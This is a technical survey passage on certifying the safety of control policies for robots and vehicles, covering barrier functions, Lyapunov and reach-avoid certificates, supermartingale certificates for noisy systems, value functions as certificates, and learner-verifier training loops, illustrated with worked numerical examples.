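The false-success rate, meaning how often the network predicted success but its own policy then failed, was 6.6% or 7.9% for a simple steered car (depending on how sharply it could turn), 20% for a simulated lunar lander, and 23.3% for a pursuit game between two cars. The team therefore recommends simulating the learned policy from the current state before relying on it. This removes false successes if the simulator is exact, but it checks only one state at a time.

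### From a learned value to a guarantee

The more recent *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) discounts the margin itself by how far in the future it occurs. Multiplying by a positive factor never changes a sign, so discounting no longer shrinks the set. In the example with the target n steps away, the value becomes −γⁿ, which is negative for every n but can be very close to zero. At γ = 0.99 and 500 steps it is about −0.007, so a network error of 0.01 can make a success look like a failure. The result applies to reaching and avoiding separately, and the paper leaves open whether the method converges when a neural network stores the values.

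Other methods train a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation directly. Jang and Xiao prove that, for avoidance problems without disturbances, a function that satisfies the equation at almost every state either equals the true value or overstates safety.

A guarantee doesn't require the exact value, however. If a function W is never above the margin, and some action keeps W from falling wherever it is at least zero, then the system can remain where W is at least zero, so all those states belong to the viability kernel. Such a function is one kind of barrier function. For the car, W = d − v²/6 meets both conditions. W = d − v²/20, which corresponds to brakes twice as strong as the real ones, does not, because it falls even under full braking whenever the car is moving.

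Jang and Xiao train networks towards inequalities of this kind, as do Givens and colleagues, so that the remaining errors tend to fall on the safe side. A simulated car using Jang and Xiao's network, which also takes obstacle positions as input, had no collisions in nine test settings. On a ten-variable quadrotor, between 0.004% and 0.16% of runs from states the network had marked as safe ended in a collision. Givens and colleagues found violations of the required inequalities at 1% to 3% of sampled states, compared with 25% to 52% for two earlier methods. Those few violations still matter, because in the six-variable aircraft problem 7.8% of runs against a learned adversary ended in a collision, compared with 9.8% under standard training, although every run began in a state known to be safe.

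Neither team claims a formal guarantee for its trained networks, since both tested them only on samples. *Safe Score Matching* (2026), which uses a learned reachability value to choose actions, also cautions that its implementation "is not by itself an oracle safety guarantee".

Other researchers check the network over a whole region. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) uses a solver to search for any state and time at which the network's error in the Hamilton-Jacobi equation exceeds a chosen bound. If the solver finds a counterexample, the network trains further and the search starts again. Once the solver proves none exists, the bound yields one set that must contain the true reachable set and another that must lie inside it. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) also trains on counterexamples, and uses mixed-integer programming,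 an exact optimisation method, to certify the final set. These checks take a lot of computation, but they cover the states that training never sampled.

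## Certificates for systems without randomness

When the closed loop is deterministic, it takes only a few lines to prove that a certificate's conditions guarantee the intended property. A barrier function proves that the system avoids the unsafe set, and a Lyapunov function proves that it converges. A reach-avoid certificate combines the two by proving that the system reaches a target without entering the unsafe set.

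### Barrier functions

In 2004, Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, proposed a way to prove safety without computing which states the system can reach. It uses a function B that assigns a number to each state. For a system that moves in steps, B is a barrier function if

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every state in the initial set,
- B(x) > 0 at every state in the unsafe set, and
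- whenever B(x) ≤ 0, B is also at most 0 at the next state.

B starts at or below zero, and no step can take it from there to a positive value, so it is never positive. Since B is positive at every unsafe state, the system never enters one. The states with B ≤ 0 form an invariant set that contains the initial set and lies inside the safe set.

In the one-number example from earlier, the closed loop is x(t+1) = 0.8x(t), the system starts with |x| at most 1, and the unsafe set is |x| at least 3. The function B(x) = |x| − 2 is a barrier function for this system. It is at most −1 on the initial set and at least 1 on the unsafe set. If B is at most 0, then |x| is at most 2, so the next state has |x| at most 1.6 and B at most −0.4.

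Prajna and Jadbabaie worked in continuous time, where the dynamics give the state's velocity and a condition on B's rate of change replaces the condition on the next state. Their main theorem requires only that B is not increasing at states where B = 0, since B has to pass through zero before it becomes positive. Taken literally, this condition is too weak. Suppose the state moves right at speed 1 from x = −1, x = 1 is unsafe, and B = x³. Then B is −1 at the start and 1 at the unsafe state, and its rate of change, 3x², is zero where B is zero. Every condition holds, but the system reaches the unsafe state after two seconds.

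Maghenem and Sanfelice (2022), in *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions*, give conditions under which checking only the boundary is enough. The velocity must not change arbitrarily fast between neighbouring states, and the slope of B must not be zero on the boundary, which rules out B = x³. Prajna and Jadbabaie also give a stricter version, in which B must not increase anywhere, and this also rules out x³. The average of two functions that satisfy the stricter version also satisfies it, so the search for B is a convex optimisation problem. Standard software can solve this problem if the dynamics and B are polynomials, but a closed loop with a neural network is usually not polynomial.

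A barrier function does not prove that a system will reach its target. Under the policy u = 0, the state stays constant, so B = |x| − 2 is a valid barrier function, even though a system that starts at x = 1 will never reach the target.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V measures progress towards a point x* where the system comes to rest. For systems that move in steps, V must be zero at x* and positive everywhere else, and it must decrease at every step that starts away from x* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*). Engineers often think of V as energy that friction drains away. In the one-number example, V = |x| meets the conditions because its next value, 0.8|x|, is less than |x| unless x is zero.

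The proof that the system converges also assumes that V and the closed loop are continuous, and that the states where V is at most its starting value form a closed and bounded set. V keeps falling but cannot go below zero, so it converges to some value c. If c were positive, the trajectory would stay among states where V lies between c and its starting value. These states form a closed and bounded set that does not contain x*, so the drop in V per step has a positive minimum δ there. V would then fall by at least δ at every step and eventually drop below c, which is a contradiction. Therefore c is zero, and the state approaches x*.

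If the closed loop is not continuous, V can decrease at every step without the system converging to zero. For example, suppose the state x is between 0 and 1, and the closed loop halves x if it is at most 0.5 and otherwise moves it halfway towards 0.5. V = x decreases from every state except zero, but a system that starts at 1 goes to 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, and never gets below 0.5. Standard neural networks are continuous, but a controller that switches between several networks may not be.

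A Lyapunov function does not prove safety either, because the path to x* may pass through the unsafe set. In the one-number example, if the states between 0.6 and 0.7 were unsafe, a system starting at 1 would move to 0.8 and then enter the unsafe set at 0.64, even though V decreases at every step.

### One function for avoidance and arrival

Mandal and colleagues combine the two ideas in a single function V with three constants β, α and ε, where α is greater than β and ε is greater than zero. V is a reach-avoid certificate if

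- V(x) ≤ β at every state in the initial set,
- V(x) ≥ α at every state in the unsafe set, and
- V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))) ≥ ε at every non-target state where V(x) ≤ β.

The last of these is the decrease condition. V must also have a lower bound m, as any function computed in ordinary computer arithmetic does. The following proof shows that the system arrives safely.

1. The system starts in the initial set, so V is at most β. If it is already in the target set, there is nothing left to prove.
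2. Otherwise the decrease condition applies, and V falls by at least ε. It is then still below β, so the condition applies again at the next non-target state. If the system has not arrived by step t, V is at most β − tε.
3. Every state up to and including arrival therefore has V ≤ β. Unsafe states have V ≥ α, which is greater than β, so none of these states is unsafe.
4. At a non-target state on the trajectory, V still has to fall by ε without going below m, so it is at least m + ε. If the system has not arrived by step t, then m + ε ≤ β − tε, which means that t + 1 ≤ (β − m)/ε. The system therefore arrives within (β − m)/ε steps.

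The one-number example can use V = |x|, β = 1, α = 3 and ε = 0.02. V is at most 1 on the initial set and at least 3 on the unsafe set. The target set is |x| ≤ 0.1, and outside it V falls by 0.2|x| per step, which is more than 0.02. With m = 0, the system reaches the target set in at most 50 steps. Because V stays above 0.1 outside the target set, it can fall by at most 0.9 before the system arrives, which tightens the bound to 45 steps.

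The true worst case is 11 steps. The bound is loose because ε has to hold even where V falls most slowly, which is just outside the target. At x = 1, V falls by 0.2, ten times as much as it does there. A better choice of V makes the bound tight. Let V be the natural logarithm of |x| outside the target and −3 inside it, with β = 0, α = 1.09 and ε = 0.22. Multiplying x by 0.8 lowers the logarithm of |x| by 0.223 wherever x is, and V is above −2.303 outside the target. The system can therefore still be outside the target after 10 steps but not after 11.

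Certificates for neural policies can be much looser. Mandal and colleagues used β = 1 and ε = 0.0000001 for their docking spacecraft, with V equal to −10 in the target set. If that is the lowest value V takes anywhere, the proof guarantees arrival within 110 million steps, although the trained networks typically docked in about 50. This proves that the spacecraft eventually docks, but the bound is too loose to show whether it docks before the fuel runs out.

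A suitable V is often hard to guess. In docking, the deputy often spirals in, so its distance from the chief, the obvious candidate, may not decrease steadily. Mandal and colleagues tried to prove docking from simple properties, such as a decrease in distance over a few steps, but kept finding counterexamples, typically where the deputy was close to the chief along one axis. They eventually trained a second neural network to serve as V.

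### Cases that test the definition

Suppose the policy in the one-number example works as before outside the target set, but sends the state to 5 from anywhere inside it. V = |x| still satisfies every condition, because the decrease condition exempts target states. The system reaches the target and enters the unsafe set one step later. It still meets the reach-avoid specification, but not the stricter version that Mandal and colleagues use. Their proof covers the trajectory only until it reaches the target.

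One more condition closes this gap: V must be at most β one step after every target state where V ≤ β. V then never rises above β again, so the system avoids the unsafe set forever and returns to the target whenever it leaves. If the policy also takes every target state to a target state, the system never leaves the target. The original one-number policy meets this condition, since it moves any state within 0.1 of zero to within 0.08 of zero.

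Meng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints*, call the requirement to reach a target set and stay there a reach-avoid-stay specification. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, apply the same requirement to groups of robots and vehicles. They use Lyapunov functions to prove that it is met, because a system that converges to a point well inside its target set must eventually stay in the set.

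The policy u = 0 passed the barrier test but cannot pass this one. It leaves the state unchanged, so no choice of V gives the required decrease of at least ε > 0.

The flawed policy from earlier is a harder case. It sends the state from a tiny interval just above x = 0.5 into the unsafe set. The decrease condition fails in that interval, so V = |x| is not a certificate for this policy. But the interval contains only one in 200,000 of the states between −1 and 1, so a check of 10,000 random states would miss the flaw about 95% of the time. Checking one random state is even less likely to reveal the flaw than a test run from a random start, because a run passes through several states.

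Sampling can still weed out bad candidates. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), language models propose certificates and a program first tests each one on sampled states. A violation is enough to reject a candidate, but one that passes still needs formal verification.

### When a safe action exists but the policy does not take it

The certificates so far all concern a fixed policy. A control barrier function concerns the system before anyone has chosen one. Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, define it for continuous time as a function h that is at least zero on a chosen set and negative outside it, the opposite sign convention to B. At every state in the set, some action u must satisfy

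rate of change of h under u ≥ −κ(h(x))

Here κ is an increasing function with κ(0) = 0. This means h can fall quickly far from the edge of the set, where h is large, but cannot fall at the edge, where h is zero. A policy that always picks an action satisfying this inequality keeps the system in the set, as long as the policy does not change too abruptly from state to state and the slope of h is not zero at the edge.

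Like a control-invariant set, a control barrier function does not show that a particular policy is safe. In the one-number system, where x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), the function h = 1 − |x| meets the discrete-time condition because the action u = −0.2x keeps h from falling. But under the policy u = 0.2x, the state grows by 20% at every step and, starting from x = 1, enters the unsafe set at the seventh step. Control barrier functions are mainly useful for choosing or correcting actions while the system runs.

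Cao and colleagues draw the same distinction between proving that an allowed action exists at each state and proving that a given policy works. But the names do not always reflect this distinction. Mandal and colleagues, for example, treat "control barrier function" as another name for a barrier function, even though their certificates concern particular networks.

Even if a safe action exists at every state, a neural network may be unable to choose one everywhere. Mestres and Cortés construct a system with two state variables that must stay inside a disc. The safe actions form two separate groups, one available only when the first variable is at least 1 and the other only when it is at most 2. Any safe policy has to jump from one group to the other somewhere in between, so no continuous policy is safe, and this includes standard neural networks.

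Safety can also conflict with progress, because in some states no action may both keep h high enough and lower a Lyapunov function. Drawing on earlier work, Mestres and Cortés show that if the unsafe set contains a bounded obstacle, such as a pillar in an open room, no single function can combine the control versions of the two certificates over the whole safe set. Intuitively, a robot can pass the pillar on the left or on the right, and somewhere behind it a policy has to switch from one to the other. A reach-avoid certificate can avoid this problem because its decrease condition covers only states where V ≤ β. The designer can leave the states around the switch out of the initial set and let V exceed β there.

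### Does every successful policy have a certificate?

If V can be any function, a policy that safely reaches the target from every initial state almost always has a certificate. Let V(x) be the number of steps that the policy takes to reach the target from x without entering the unsafe set. Let N be the largest such number for any state in the initial set, and set V to N + 1 at every state from which the policy takes longer or does not arrive safely. Then V is at most N on the initial set, equals N + 1 on the unsafe set, and falls by exactly 1 at each step on the way to the target, so it is a reach-avoid certificate with β = N, α = N + 1 and ε = 1. For the one-number example, it gives the exact bound of 11 steps.

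The only exceptions are policies that always reach the target, but with no single limit on the number of steps that holds for every start. For example, if x doubles at every step and the target is x ≥ 1, x reaches the target from every positive start, but the number of steps grows without limit as the start approaches zero. No reach-avoid certificate can cover all the starts between 0 and 1, because it would imply such a limit.

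For safety alone, Ratschan (2017) points out in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* that the set of all states reachable from the initial set is always invariant and, if the system is safe, proves it. But both constructions require knowing where every trajectory goes. The step count is also discontinuous, so a continuous network cannot reproduce it exactly. In the one-number example, it jumps from 10 to 11 near x = 0.931.

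Converse theorems derive the existence of a certificate from the behaviour of the system, and most of them concern continuous or smooth certificates. An early example is in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Rantzer, 2005), which starts with a four-state system. State 1 is the initial state, state 4 is unsafe, and the system can move from 1 to 2 and from 2 to either 3 or 4. A barrier function B must be larger at state 4 than at state 1 but may not rise along any move, so none exists for this system. If the move from 2 to 4 is reversed, the system is safe, and setting B to 1 at state 4 and to 0 elsewhere works. Any system with finitely many states is safe exactly when it has a barrier function. For continuous systems, Prajna and Rantzer could prove this only under an extra assumption, which excludes systems with a resting point in the region studied.

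Some restriction is unavoidable, because some safe systems have no continuous barrier function B that depends only on the state. Maghenem and Sanfelice describe a smooth system in the plane whose origin is a resting point, surrounded by infinitely many circular orbits of ever smaller radius. The initial set is the origin, and every other state is unsafe. The system is safe because a trajectory that starts at the origin stays there. A barrier function would have to be higher on every circle than at the origin, without rising along any trajectory. But trajectories between neighbouring circles spiral outwards, so a continuous B that never rises along them cannot be higher on an outer circle than on an inner one. Since the inner circles shrink towards the origin, B cannot be higher on any circle than at the origin. Maghenem and Sanfelice prove that, under mild conditions, every safe system has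 a barrier function if B may also depend on time.

That system is safe only if it is never disturbed, because the slightest push off the origin is a violation. Ratschan excludes such cases by considering only robustly safe systems, which remain safe even if errors up to some fixed size disturb their velocity at every moment. If the safe set is bounded and the initial and unsafe sets do not touch, every robustly safe system with smooth dynamics has a barrier function. *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, 2020) shows that a Lyapunov function for a set of states can serve as the barrier function. The restriction to robustly safe systems is fairly acceptable in engineering, since few people would want to certify a machine that is safe only when undisturbed.

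Meng and colleagues prove a similar result for safety and convergence together. If a system converges to a closed and bounded set while avoiding a closed unsafe set, there is a single smooth function that proves both properties for every starting state from which the system achieves them. The theorem requires only a limit on how fast the velocity can change between neighbouring states, so the dynamics need not be smooth. This matters for neural policies because many networks use the function max(0, x), which has a kink at zero. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not show how to construct the certifying function.

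For systems without a fixed policy, *Necessary and Sufficient Lyapunov-Like Conditions for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) gives conditions that hold exactly when, from each initial state, some sequence of actions leads safely to the target. The approach chooses actions at random. If the dynamics are continuous and the safe and target sets are open, sequences close to a successful one also succeed, so whenever a successful sequence exists, random actions have a nonzero probability of success. Results about random systems then provide the certificate, although a continuous certificate requires a further assumption.

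### What a small network can represent

In the one-number example, a network with two neurons can represent |x| exactly, because |x| equals max(0, x) + max(0, −x). In general, a sufficiently large network can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set as closely as desired, and a certificate whose conditions hold with some margin can tolerate some error. If a network's output is always within 0.005 of |x|, it is at most 1.005 on the initial set and at least 2.995 on the unsafe set. The error reduces the original decrease of 0.02 per step by at most 0.01, so the network is still a certificate with ε = 0.01. The bound on the number of steps to arrival rises from 45 to 91.

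This argument gives no useful limit on the size of the network, and larger networks are harder to check. Mandal and colleagues used two hidden layers of 30 neurons for V. With starting positions up to 4 m from the chief along each axis, none of their attempts to find a single certificate succeeded within 12 hours. They then reached 11 m with a chain of certificates, in which each one guides the deputy into a region that the next one covers. The task at 4 m was therefore possible, although this does not show that one network of that size could have certified it. For large groups of vehicles, Zhou and colleagues give each vehicle its own functions, because a single function would need the states of all the vehicles as input and would be impractical to find.

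A failed search for a certificate is weak evidence that the policy is unsafe. Xue notes that the conditions themselves may be too strict, and a counterexample to them rules out only the candidate function with its constants. The one-number policy is safe, but V = |x| fails with ε = 0.05 because V falls by only 0.04 at x = 0.2. The same V works with ε = 0.02.

An automatic checker can also fail to confirm a valid certificate. Cao and colleagues verified certificates for 81 of 105 benchmark systems. For 22 of the 81, automatic solvers alone could not settle whether the certificate was valid, and the proof needed Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs. Cao and colleagues therefore distinguish "unresolved" from "rejected". Proving that a policy is unsafe requires finding a trajectory that starts in the initial set and enters the unsafe set.

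## Certificates for systems with randomness

The certificates so far need a function that falls at every step outside the target. When chance affects the system, that is often impossible, even for a policy that always succeeds. Suppose that a random push moves the one-number system at every step:

x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + w(t), where w(t) is +0.3 or −0.3 with equal odds

The system still starts with |x| at most 1, and the unsafe set is still |x| at least 3, but the target set is now |x| at most 0.6. If every push happens to be +0.3, a system that starts at x = 1 moves to 1.1, 1.18, 1.244 and so on towards 1.5, and never reaches the target. So no function can fall by at least ε at every step whatever the push, because that would imply that this trajectory reaches the target.

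Yet that trajectory hardly matters, because ten positive pushes in a row have a probability of about one in a thousand, and an endless series has probability zero. In *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025) consider it unreasonably conservative in many practical settings to require success on trajectories of probability zero. The alternative is to let the function rise sometimes, as long as it falls on average.

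### Supermartingales

A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given the past, is no higher than its current value. A gambler's money in a casino is an example, because each bet loses money on average even though some bets win. If the game were fair, the money would be a martingale, whose expected next value equals its current value.

Suppose the gambler starts with 1 coin, cannot borrow, and goes home on reaching 9. The chance of reaching 9 is at most 1/9, because a higher chance would leave the gambler with more than 1 coin on average, which a fair or losing game does not allow. More generally, by Ville's maximal inequality, a supermartingale that is never negative reaches a level λ with probability at most its starting value divided by λ, even over an unlimited number of steps.

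### The reach-avoid supermartingale

Žikelić and colleagues built a certificate on this inequality. For a fixed policy and a required probability p below 1, a reach-avoid supermartingale is a continuous function V such that

- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state,
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every state in the initial set,
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every state in the unsafe set, and
- E[V(next state)] ≤ V(x) − ε, for some fixed ε > 0, at every non-target state where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

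E is the average over the random disturbance. The deterministic certificate only required V to be higher on the unsafe set than on the initial set. With randomness, the ratio between the two levels matters because it determines the probability. V must be at least 100 on the unsafe set for p = 0.99, and at least 1,000 for p = 0.999.

The proof that the system succeeds with probability at least p uses a threshold λ = 1/(1 − p) and a quantity Y. Along a trajectory, Y equals V until V reaches λ or the system enters the target. From then on, Y stays at λ if V reached λ, and at 0 if the system entered the target while V was still below λ.

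1. Y is a supermartingale and is never negative. Before the trajectory stops, V falls by at least ε on average at each step. Replacing V with λ or 0 at the stop cannot raise it, because V is at least λ in one case and at least 0 in the other. After the stop, Y is constant.
2. Y starts at 1 or below, so by the maximal inequality it reaches λ with probability at most 1/λ, which is 1 − p.
3. The supermartingale convergence theorem, a classical result of Joseph Doob, states that a supermartingale that is never negative approaches some finite value with probability 1. Y cannot hover between 0 and λ forever, because it keeps losing at least ε per step on average until the trajectory stops. Since Y cannot lose more than its starting value, the average number of steps before the stop is at most V(x(0))/ε. The trajectory therefore stops with probability 1.
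4. With probability 1, then, Y ends at either λ or 0. It ends at λ with probability at most 1 − p, so it ends at 0 with probability at least p. In that case the system has entered the target while V stayed below λ. Unsafe states have V ≥ λ, so the system has not visited any of them.

The same argument gives each starting state x its own bound, 1 − V(x)/λ, which is better than p wherever V(x) is below 1. *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026) extends the pattern to systems whose motion is interrupted by contacts, after proving that only finitely many contacts can occur in a finite time.

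### The noisy example

For the system with random pushes, V = x² works. Its average at the next state is

½(0.8x + 0.3)² + ½(0.8x − 0.3)² = 0.64x² + 0.09

so V falls by 0.36x² − 0.09 on average. The fall is smallest just outside the target, where |x| is 0.6 and it equals 0.0396. V is at most 1 on the initial set and at least 9 on the unsafe set. Setting 1/(1 − p) = 9 gives p = 8/9, so the certificate proves that the system reaches the target safely with a probability of at least 88.9%.

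The true probability is 1. If |x| is at most 1.5, then at the next step it is at most 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.5, so a system that starts within 1 of zero never gets further than 1.5 from it, and V never reaches 9. Every trajectory stops with probability 1, so it stops in the target with probability 1. The time bound is also loose, since the proof gives an average of at most 1/0.0396, or about 25 steps, and the true average from x = 1 is about 2.5.

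The bound is this cautious because the average of V = x² at the next state depends on the noise only through the push's mean, 0, and variance, 0.09. If the push were instead 0 on 99% of steps, +3 on 0.5% and −3 on 0.5%, its mean and variance would be the same, so V = x² would again certify 8/9. But this system can fail, because a single push of +3 takes it from x = 1 to 3.8. About 1.5% of trajectories from x = 1 enter the unsafe set before they reach the target. A certified probability of 8/9 therefore means only that the failure rate is at most 1/9. The actual rate may be far lower, so the certified probability is a poor basis for comparing two systems.

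A different V can do better. For the original pushes of 0.3, consider

V = x² + 60 × max(0, |x| − 1.5)

Once |x| is at most 1.5, the added term is zero and stays zero. When |x| is above 1.5, either push brings the state closer to zero, so the added term cannot rise. V still falls by at least 0.0396 on average outside the target, but it is now at least 99 on the unsafe set, which gives p = 98/99. Replacing 60 with 660 raises p to 998/999. With the rare pushes of 3, the same term would violate the decrease condition, because one push from x = 1 would raise the term from 0 to 138.

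However, a steep function is harder to check at every state because it has a large Lipschitz constant, meaning that its output can change quickly between neighbouring states.

### Why certainty needs another route

Making V steeper brings p as close to 1 as desired, but p cannot equal 1. The threshold 1/(1 − p) would then be infinite, and V cannot reach it because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of states has a largest value. Žikelić and colleagues therefore exclude p = 1 unless the unsafe set is empty.

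If the unsafe set is empty, the third condition disappears, and V only has to fall on average at every non-target state. V is then called a ranking supermartingale, and it proves that the system reaches the target with probability 1. Zikelic traces ranking supermartingales to work by Harold Kushner in 1966. If there is no target and ε is zero, the reach-avoid supermartingale becomes a stochastic barrier function, which Prajna, Jadbabaie and George Pappas introduced in 2004 to bound the probability of ever entering the unsafe set. ε has to be zero in this case because a nonnegative function cannot keep falling by a fixed amount forever.

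A two-stage proof can still establish certainty for the noisy example. First, B = |x| − 1.5 is a barrier function that works for both pushes, so the system never leaves the set |x| ≤ 1.5, which contains no unsafe states. Second, V = x² is a ranking supermartingale within that set, so the system reaches the target with probability 1.

A single function can also prove that success is certain if it meets different conditions. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a function v, interpretable as a cautious estimate of the probability of success. The function must be at least p on the initial set, at most 1 on the target and at most 0 on the unsafe set. At every other state x, the average of v at the next state must be at least v(x). If the system has no chance of staying forever in safe states without reaching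 the target, such a function exists exactly when the system succeeds with probability at least p from every initial state.

For the noisy example, v can be 1 on the safe set and 0 on the unsafe set. From any safe state, |x| is below 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 = 2.7 at the next step, so v stays at 1 and the certified probability is 1. We still need a separate proof that the system eventually reaches the target, which the reach-avoid supermartingale guarantees through ε.

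The probability of success is a value function of the kind that dynamic programming computes. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) starts from the recursion for this function over k steps, in which the probability is 1 on the target, 0 on the unsafe set, and elsewhere the average, over possible next states, of the probability with k − 1 steps left. A certificate bounds this function from below. The reach-avoid supermartingale gives the bound 1 − V(x)/λ, which is 1 − x²/9 for the noisy example with V = x². At x = 2 this bound is only 0.56, although the true probability is 1.

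Mazouz and colleagues show that the reach-avoid supermartingale is a special case of their certificate, which can use a different function for each number of remaining steps. Each function is simpler to find because it does not have to work for all time. But the conditions include a small allowance for error at every step, and these allowances add up, reducing the certified probability over a long horizon.

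Cao, Wang and colleagues also note that the reach-avoid supermartingale relies on the assumption that V meets its conditions on a set the closed loop never leaves, whatever the disturbance. In the noisy example, |x| ≤ 4 is such a set. If the push had a normal distribution, which is unbounded, the state would eventually leave any bounded set, and a check confined to a bounded region would not cover every state the system could reach.

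### Continuous time

Real machines also move between the steps of a simulation. Neustroev and colleagues therefore work with stochastic differential equations, in which a drift term describes the average motion and a diffusion term sets the strength of noise that acts at every moment. In place of the average change of V over one step, they use its average rate of change, which the generator G computes. With one state variable, and V not depending on time,

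GV = drift × V′ + ½ × diffusion² × V″

where V′ is the slope of V and V″ its curvature. Curvature matters because pushes in opposite directions do not cancel on a curved function, which is also where the 0.09 in the earlier calculation came from.

A continuous-time version of the noisy example has drift −0.2x and diffusion 0.3. For V = x², the generator gives −0.4x² + 0.09, which is at most −0.054 outside the target, so the certified probability is again 8/9. The true probability is below 1 because this kind of noise can carry the state to 3 before it reaches the target, but from x = 1 this happens in only about one in 20 million trajectories.

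Neustroev and colleagues also require the system to stay in the target after reaching it. Their certificate uses four levels, α_S < β_S < α_RA < β_RA. V is at most α_RA on the initial set and at least β_RA on the unsafe set. All states with V ≤ β_S lie inside the target, and V falls on average wherever it is between α_S and β_RA. According to their theorem, the system reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − α_RA/β_RA. Once V has fallen to α_S, the system stays in the target forever with probability at least 1 − α_S/β_S.

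The bound on arrival follows the proof given above, but the proof of the bound on staying has a gap. It applies the maximal inequality to V after arrival, which requires that V never again rise on average. The conditions do not ensure this where V is below α_S. In the continuous example with a target of |x| ≤ 1.6, V = x² meets the conditions with α_S = 0.25 and β_S = 2.5, which would give a 90% probability of staying forever. But the true probability is zero, because noise of constant strength eventually carries the state out of any bounded target.

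Neustroev and colleagues assume that the noise vanishes at the system's resting point, which excludes this example. But one of their two test systems, a pendulum, has noise of constant strength. Even if the noise does vanish at the resting point, the system may be driven away from it and never settle. The argument would hold if V also did not increase on average where it is below α_S.

Later work builds on the arrival part. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses it to train a controller and a certificate together. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) examines when smooth certificates must exist.

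### Value functions as certificates

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate the policy's value function, which assigns a number to each state. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that under a suitable reward this function contains a certificate.

The simplest case has a target that the closed loop never leaves. The reward is 1 at every step in the target and 0 elsewhere, so the largest possible return is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). If V_π is the policy's value function, the certificate is

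W(x) = 1/(1 − γ) − V_π(x)

Without randomness, a state n steps from the target has the value γⁿ/(1 − γ), so W = 1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹. W is a count of the remaining steps, with distant steps weighted less, much like the step count used as a certificate for deterministic systems. In the one-number system without noise and with target |x| ≤ 0.1, the state x = 1 is 11 steps away. With γ = 0.99, W is about 10.5 there and falls by 0.90 at the first step. With random dynamics, W falls on average, because each step removes one factor of γ from the return still to come.

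The full theorem covers any specification in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "reach b and never enter a hole" or "keep returning to a". An automaton tracks a run's progress and turns the requirement into pairs of sets A and B: if the run visits A infinitely often, it must also visit B infinitely often. The certificate, a Streett supermartingale, must fall by at least ε on average in A outside B, and must not rise on average at states outside both sets. The reward is 1 in B, and also in states from which the run is certain never to visit A or B again. The theorem has three assumptions about the policy:

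- There is a known set of states that contains every starting state and that the closed loop never leaves.
- From every state in this set, the system reaches a rewarded state with probability 1. This amounts to assuming that the policy already satisfies the specification almost surely.
- From states in A outside B, the average time to reach a rewarded state stays below a single fixed limit.

Requiring a finite average time to reach the target excludes some systems that reach it with probability 1. For example, a walker on an endless line who steps left or right with equal odds reaches any given point with probability 1, but the average time to get there is infinite.

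Because of these assumptions, the result does not make reward maximisation safe. It shows that a successful policy's value function can prove that the policy succeeds, but not that training will find such a policy. It also applies only to policies that succeed with probability 1, so it provides no certificate for a policy that succeeds 99% of the time.

The reward is also difficult to use in practice because a designer seldom knows from which states a run will never visit A or B again. If the requirement is only to keep returning to a target, the designer doesn't need to know this, and a reward of 1 in the target is enough. For other requirements, Abate and colleagues offer a second reward that penalises visits to A outside B, rewards visits to B, and discounts only at those states. It depends only on the specification, except that the ratio of reward to penalty must be large enough, and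 how large depends on how often the system visits A before reaching B.

They tested both rewards on a 20-by-20 grid with walls and holes. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and slips to each side with probability 1/6. For each of eight specifications, they took one policy that succeeds with probability 1 and one that does not, solved linear equations to get the exact value function, and checked the certificate's conditions at every reachable state. All the successful policies yielded valid certificates and none of the others did. They confirmed independently which policies succeed with PRISM, an established program for analysing finite random systems. The other policies succeed with probabilities between 2% and 83%.

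The tests confirm the theorem on problems PRISM could already solve. The hoped-for use is in continuous systems, where a neural network would have to estimate the value function from sampled runs. Abate and colleagues leave this to future work. Far from the target, W barely falls from one step to the next, so small estimation errors could matter a great deal, as with the discounted margins described earlier.

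A learned value function is therefore only a candidate certificate that still needs checking. If it passes, the guarantee holds even when the theorem's assumptions about the policy can't be confirmed. If it fails because the estimate is too rough, Abate and colleagues leave open how to find and correct the errors in practice.

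## Training a policy and its certificate together

The learner-verifier loop trains a candidate certificate and checks it over the whole region of interest. If the check finds counterexamples, which show where the certificate fails, the loop adds them to the training data and trains again. Most versions train the policy at the same time, so that policy and certificate adapt to each other.

### The loop in its first neural form

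*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) introduced the version that much later work follows. Similar loops already existed for polynomial Lyapunov functions, but they could not search for an explicit controller and its Lyapunov function at the same time. Chang and colleagues made the Lyapunov function V a small neural network and trained it together with the controller. They wanted a continuous-time system to converge to a resting point at zero, so V must be zero at that point, and positive and decreasing over time everywhere else.

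Training needs a single number that measures how badly a candidate violates these conditions. The paper calls this number the Lyapunov risk:

risk = average over sampled states of [ max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, rate of change of V at x) ] + V(0)²

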